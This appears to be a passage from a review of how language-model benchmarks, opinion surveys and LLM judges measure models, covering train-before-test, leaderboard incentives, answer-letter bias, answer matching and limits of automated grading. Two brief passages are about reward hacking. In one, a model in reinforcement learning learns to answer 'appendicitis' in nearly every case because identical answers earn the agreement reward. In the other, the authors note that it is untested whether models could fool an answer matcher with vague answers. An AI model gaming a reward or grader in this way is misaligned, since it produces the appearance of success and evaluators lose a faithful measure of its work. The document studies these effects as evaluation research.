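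Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and scientific preprints, all from 2025, so none of the models could have seen them in pretraining. Under direct evaluation, the perplexity rankings agreed with one another (0.76) much more than with the benchmark rankings (0.48). After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the texts as well as on the benchmarks, the agreement with the benchmarks rose to 0.74.

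They also compared perplexity before fine-tuning with benchmark results afterwards. For base models, τ was 0.78. This is their best evidence that train-before-test brings out a property the models already had, because fine-tuning could not have affected perplexity measured beforehand. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity becomes a poor guide to its quality.

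The researchers looked for a common factor behind all the scores. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then used principal component analysis to find the one number per model that accounts for the most variation in the table. This number accounted for 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% under train-before-test. Within the Qwen family alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. A model's number also rises with its pretraining compute. On these benchmarks, much of the apparent specialisation of released models may therefore come from differences in preparation. However, a strong common factor was likely because the models varied so much in size, and smaller differences in skill could still matter between two models of equal size.

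### Potential or performance

Most people use a model as its developer released it, so its score after fine-tuning may be of little use to them. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend train-before-test alongside direct evaluation. Direct evaluation measures a model's present performance, while train-before-test measures what they call its potential, the level it can reach after adaptation. Zhang's blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* recommends direct rankings to users who want a model that works immediately. Potential matters more to people who will fine-tune a model on their own data, or to developers deciding which version to keep training.

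Users could also ignore general rankings and look at the benchmark closest to their own work. The researchers object that benchmarks of the same skill give contradictory rankings under direct evaluation, and that no benchmark matches an application exactly. These are good reasons not to trust a single public benchmark, but they matter less to users who can test the candidate models on a sample of their own work, since those users don't need the ranking to hold anywhere else.

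A harder objection is that fine-tuning may erase real differences. If a developer has taught its model arithmetic and an evaluator then teaches arithmetic to all its rivals, the model's lead shrinks, even though customers would have benefited from its better arithmetic. The perplexity result for base models shows that the fine-tuned rankings reflect something that was there before fine-tuning, but useful differences may still have been lost. Greater agreement between benchmarks doesn't rule this out, because they would also agree more if, after fine-tuning, they all mainly measured how quickly a model learns from examples.

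Many newer benchmarks also have no training data, and Zhang and colleagues urge designers to supply some. Fine-tuning is expensive, but they argue that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if rankings carried over from one to another. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so for now evaluators can't apply the method to many of the leading ones. The researchers blame the companies and hope that the method will give them a reason to change. None of the 24 benchmarks tested models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, so it is unclear whether equal preparation would make rankings on agent benchmarks agree.

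### Replacing the training data

Wang and Heckel, at the Technical University of Munich, address the shortage of training data with a version of train-before-test based on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They used it to train the mathematical models briefly, in two stages. The first uses the single question with a known answer to teach the model the format. In the second, the model attempts each of the other questions 32 times, and the training rewards its most common answer.

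On GSM8K and MathQA, this raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.58 to 0.91. On a set of MATH problems, changing the single example in the first stage altered a model's accuracy by less than one point, so the method avoids the sensitivity to training data that Wang and Heckel had found in ordinary fine-tuning. To check whether training on the test questions gave models an unfair advantage, they also trained models on half of these problems and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was nearly the same on each. For one small model on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

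They then used it on a benchmark of hospital cases that has no training set. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and two Qwen models reached roughly the accuracy of human doctors. Without the first stage, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because if a model always gives the same answer, its answers always agree with each other.

The method works only where agreement between attempts is a reasonable sign that the answer is correct. Wang and Heckel say it doesn't suit writing code, and they haven't tried it on agents. It still requires an evaluator to train the model, so it doesn't solve the problem of closed models.

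### Why developers prepare for the test

Developers benefit from preparing for a benchmark because a higher rank brings users and attention. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) used game theory to study whether a different testing protocol could remove this incentive. Their protocol, tune-before-test, is the same as train-before-test.

In the game-theoretic model, the benchmark's designer first announces how much tuning every model will receive, which may be none. The developers then simultaneously choose how much extra training to do for the benchmark. Each model has a fixed underlying quality, which the developers know but the designer doesn't. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its extra training. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

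The results depend on several assumptions. Each additional unit of training costs at least as much as the one before. With equal training, a better model scores higher. Extra training raises scores by less and less until they level off. The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one must not shrink as the target score rises. Finally, a tie must not favour the weaker model.

Chen and colleagues proved that under these assumptions, no developer does any extra training in any equilibrium. The models in an equilibrium must already rank by quality, so the weakest model's developer gains nothing from extra training and stops. The developer of the next weakest model can then stop without losing its place, and so on up the ranking.

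But this equilibrium exists only if overtaking the next model costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth. Suppose first place is worth 100 and the second-placed developer can take it with training that costs 10. It will do so, and the leader will respond by training too. Both keep adding training until the weaker developer gives up because the contest is too expensive. The leader can then stop training as well, which makes overtaking cheap again.

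Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium. Their proof covers only benchmarks where at least one developer would gain more by overtaking the one ranked just above it than it would spend doing so, which is likely when scores are close. The proof also assumes that each developer settles on a fixed amount of training, so it does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose the amount at random.

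Tuning every model first means that a developer needs more training to overtake a rival, because all the models move to the flatter part of the curve, where further training adds little. Once the designer tunes them enough that overtaking isn't worth the extra training for any developer, the only equilibrium is one where no developer trains further, and the models rank by quality.

To see how large the effect might be, the researchers trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of common sense, and used size as a stand-in for quality. Without prior tuning, 18 additional training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking took 384,668 more. The researchers got the second number by extending fitted curves more than a hundred times beyond the 3,000 steps they observed, so only its rough size is meaningful. The models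 also came from one family, and a weaker model from another developer might learn faster than a stronger rival, which would violate the assumption about catching up. The theory leaves out noisy scores and developers' uncertainty about their rivals. Chen and colleagues call the protocol useful but imperfect.

### Two cases from the frontier

Evaluators of the most capable models face similar problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on these tasks, which Epoch's staff graded by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

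Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work, including that developers sometimes train a model for the benchmark and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Similar overall scores can also hide differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch tested the models as released, so its results can't separate unequal preparation from real differences in skill. For an employer choosing between the two models today, the software engineering gap matters whatever its cause.

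The other case is a disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from those figures that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

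Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to using it to set a limit on AI development. The measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game such a limit, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

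The results of Zhang and colleagues partly support both positions. Perplexity predicted the potential of base models well, as Pachocki's proposal requires, but it was a poor guide once developers had tuned their models further, which is close to Kaplan's objection. But the evidence comes from much smaller models, and from instruction tuning more than reinforcement learning. It also concerns rankings, whereas a limit depends on the score itself. For a limit to work, a given perplexity would have to indicate the same ability at every company. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, so developers would first have to agree on a common text.

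## What models' answers measure in surveys, multiple-choice tests and automated grading

Preparing every model equally makes rankings easier to compare, but it doesn't establish what a model's answers measure. The problem is clearest in opinion polls, which have no correct answers. Since 2023, researchers have given these polls to language models to find out whose views the models express. Hardt's group found that the answers often depend more on the labels and order of the options than on their content.

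### Reading opinions from answer letters

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out the usual method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by Pew Research, which records each respondent's age, income, religion and politics. They prompted each model with a question and its lettered options, then recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next token. If a model put 30% on "A", 10% on "B" and the rest on other text, they dropped the rest and rescaled the two letters to 75% and 25%. They treated the result as the model's distribution of opinions and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the US, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

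Santurkar and colleagues concluded that base models best matched moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, and suggested that this came from the web text used in training. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, which they noted fitted the published demographics of the workers who gave OpenAI feedback. All the models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. The differences between groups were often small. For example, ada, an early OpenAI base model, scored 0.822 for its match with moderates, 0.811 with very conservative people and 0.791 with very liberal people. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues used a similar method to compare models with the populations of 60 countries.

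### A census for language models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested this method on the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They took 25 questions from the 2019 survey, on subjects such as education, health insurance and income, and put them to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

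They measured how evenly answers were spread with normalized entropy:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that go to option i, and k is the number of options. H is 1 if every option gets an equal share and 0 if one option gets all the answers. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47.

The entropy of people's answers differs greatly between survey questions. Their answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, while most say "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The entropy of a given model's answers hardly changed from one question to another, and it tended to be higher in larger models whatever the question. This suggested that something other than the questions' content was driving the models' answers.

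To find out what, the researchers shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They then measured A-bias, a model's tendency to choose the option labelled "A" whatever that option says:

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

P("A") is the average probability of "A" over the different orderings. A model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero, because each option appears under "A" equally often. A model that always picks "A" on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. All 43 models showed substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction-tuned models showed about as much of it as base models. The researchers suspected that small models favour "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models favoured "I" instead.

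A model's adjusted response is the average of its answers over the orderings of the answer options. Suppose a model chooses "A" 80% of the time regardless of content. It answers "male" 80% of the time when "male" comes first and 20% when "female" does, so its adjusted response is 50/50. A real preference would remain after averaging. For example, a model that chooses an option 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second has an adjusted response of 80% for that option.

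Base models' adjusted responses were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. Instruction-tuned models' responses varied more between questions, but tuning clearly brought them closer to the census only among the largest models. On average, every model's responses were closer to uniform than to those of the US population or of any state. GPT-4's responses were the nearest to the human answers, but they were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

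### Why some groups look better represented

A model with uniform answers will still seem to represent some groups better than others. The researchers compared models with groups using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

KL(model ‖ group) = Σ mᵢ log₂(mᵢ / gᵢ)

Here mᵢ and gᵢ are the shares that the model and the group give to option i. If a model answers 50/50 and a group splits 60/40, the divergence is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.03 bits. If the group splits 90/10, it is about 0.74 bits. The model therefore looks far better "aligned" with the first group, whatever text it was trained on. A group split 40/60, with the opposite majority, would also get 0.03 bits. For this model, the divergence is lower the more evenly a group is split, whichever side the majority takes.

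In the real data too, models seemed to represent a group better the more evenly its answers were spread. This held both for the census questions and for the polls that Santurkar, Durmus and their colleagues had used. In the Pew polls, people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics give the most evenly spread answers within their categories, and base models had seemed to represent them best. People over 65 and widowed people give the least evenly spread answers, and base models had seemed to represent them worst. The earlier result can therefore be explained without reference to training data.

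Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they shuffled the options. That check can't rule out this explanation, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the link with entropy both before and after adjusting for option order.

The explanation is less convincing for models tuned on human feedback. One of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its choices resembled the majority views of liberals and moderates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that ordering and labelling biases could explain the apparent shift towards liberal groups, a weaker claim than they make about base models. Three large instruction-tuned Llama models also departed from the entropy pattern before adjustment.

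The researchers also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. For every model, a classifier could tell the results from real census records with more than 90% accuracy. Lisa Argyle and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3 could predict a real person's answer to one question fairly well when given their answers to all the others. The two results are compatible because filling a gap in a real person's answers is easier than inventing a full set of realistic answers.

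### Newer models and other ways of asking

The critique concerns one method, reading the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters. The researchers found similar results with eight other prompt wordings, but used these probabilities each time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Uniform answers may be reasonable when a census question is about nobody in particular, although the models gave similarly uniform answers to opinion polls.

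*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten newer open models, using 32 million simulated responses. Each prompt described a real survey respondent and asked the model to predict that person's answer. The methods included reading token probabilities, making the model write out one of the valid options, and letting it answer freely and then classifying its text.

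Token probabilities again did badly. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether they were lettered, then measured how far each model's answers agreed across the versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with the standard token-probability method, 0.74 when the model wrote out an option and 0.76 when it answered freely first. Written-out options also matched people's votes in two German elections much better than token probabilities did, but they were not significantly better on seven Pew questions about social change. Letting models reason first did not consistently help.

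These results support the criticism of letter probabilities and show that other methods give steadier answers. They don't show whose views a model expresses by default, because the prompts supplied details about each person, including party and ideology for the American voters.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) offers a partial defence of surveying models. It proposes showing a model a real respondent's earlier answers before asking the next question, and repeating this for a representative sample of people. Many models then predicted answers better than chance, and instruction-tuned models tended to do better than base models. Researchers can use this method to compare bias between the two kinds of model. But it measures how a model continues someone else's answers, and the paper acknowledges that a model with little bias on this test may still be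 biased without the added context.

Models can be poor at predicting people's survey answers even when given information about the respondent. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), GPT-4o without examples correctly predicted between 33% and 53% of people's answers on three surveys. Fine-tuning smaller models on survey data made them choose the middle of the scale less often.

Order effects also persist. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This model favoured later options, so correcting only for a preference for "A" would not have been enough. The researchers used each order for half the responses. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares people and models on the same hypothetical cases, also uses both orders. It takes the models' answers from the text they write, but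 base models often listed several options or wrote something the researchers couldn't convert into a rating.

### Answering without the question

Lettered options also affect tests that have correct answers. Newer models lead on MMLU partly because they are better at handling these options, and the options can also reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. Hardt was one of the study's two senior researchers.

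The model scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. It scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In one MMLU-Pro question about the entropy of a gas, the correct option is "0" and every other option has a unit after the number. In another, the correct option is much longer than the others. These results show that shortcuts exist, but a model given the question may not use them.

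Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead. The tested model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model is given the question, that answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers match. This is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the grader doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

To compare grading methods, the researchers used Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

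π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time if the tested model is right 70% of the time. The table shows how well each method agreed with a reliable rule-based checker on one model's answers to hard MATH problems.

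| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

When standard multiple choice erred, it mostly gave credit to a model that could not produce the answer itself. Cloze scoring, which Hardt's group had recommended for forecasting performance on tests of knowledge, did worst here, probably in part because it gives the model no chance to work through a problem.

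No rule-based checker exists for the written answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from four models on each benchmark. When large recent models were used to compare responses with the reference answers, they agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so this shows that models can match answers to a reference about as well as people can, but not that the references are right.

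Changing the format also changed the rankings, even though the questions were the same. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they had to write their own answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. This further qualifies Hardt's trust in rankings. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20% across models, and the best model scored 60%. Grading with a second model didn't raise the total cost, because models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions. They often worked out an answer, then started again when it wasn't among the options.

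Answer matching needs questions with one clear answer. Removing questions without one cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. The method doesn't suit translation, summaries, proofs or code. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

### When the judge is no better than the model

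If nobody has written a reference answer, an evaluator can ask a strong model to judge answers. The resulting rankings can be badly wrong when the judge is weaker than the models it grades, a situation Hardt worries about at the frontier. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model X gets those 80 and 10 others right, while model Y gets all 100 right. The judge marks X wrong on the 10 others but right on the remaining 10, where X and the judge made the same mistake, so X scores 90. Y scores only 80, because the judge marks it wrong on all 20 questions that the judge itself got wrong, and the ranking is reversed.

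An automated judge can agree with experts most of the time and still rank two models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the true grades 85% of the time, only a gap of more than 30 points between two models guarantees the correct order.

Evaluators can correct a judge's bias with a small set of human labels. They average the judge's scores over a large set of answers, then add the average difference between human and judge scores on the small set. Dorner and colleagues studied how many human labels this can save, assuming that each answer is either right or wrong, that evaluators choose items at random, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. Under these conditions, even the best method reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation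 between the judge's scores and the true ones.

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's grades are correct at least half the time but no more often than the tested model's answers. In that case, adding the judge's verdicts can at most double the effective number of human labels. An evaluator who would otherwise need 2,000 human labels still needs at least 1,000, however many verdicts the judge provides.

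A good model makes few mistakes, and a weaker judge makes at least as many. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time also makes 100 errors. At best, it flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones, so half its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones, ρ², is then 0.44, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. If the judge instead approves every answer, it is still right 90% of the time but provides no information.

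In practice, savings were often much smaller than the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In earlier studies by other groups, the judge rarely added the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels.

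The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when evaluators can train a specialised judge that is more accurate than the tested model. Answer matching makes grading easier, but someone still has to supply a correct reference answer for every question.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods that save effort by running a new model on at most 50 items and using older models' results to predict its full benchmark score. Across 19 benchmarks, the methods generally worked well for models similar to earlier ones. For models better than any seen before, most predicted the full score no better than the model's average score on 50 random items.
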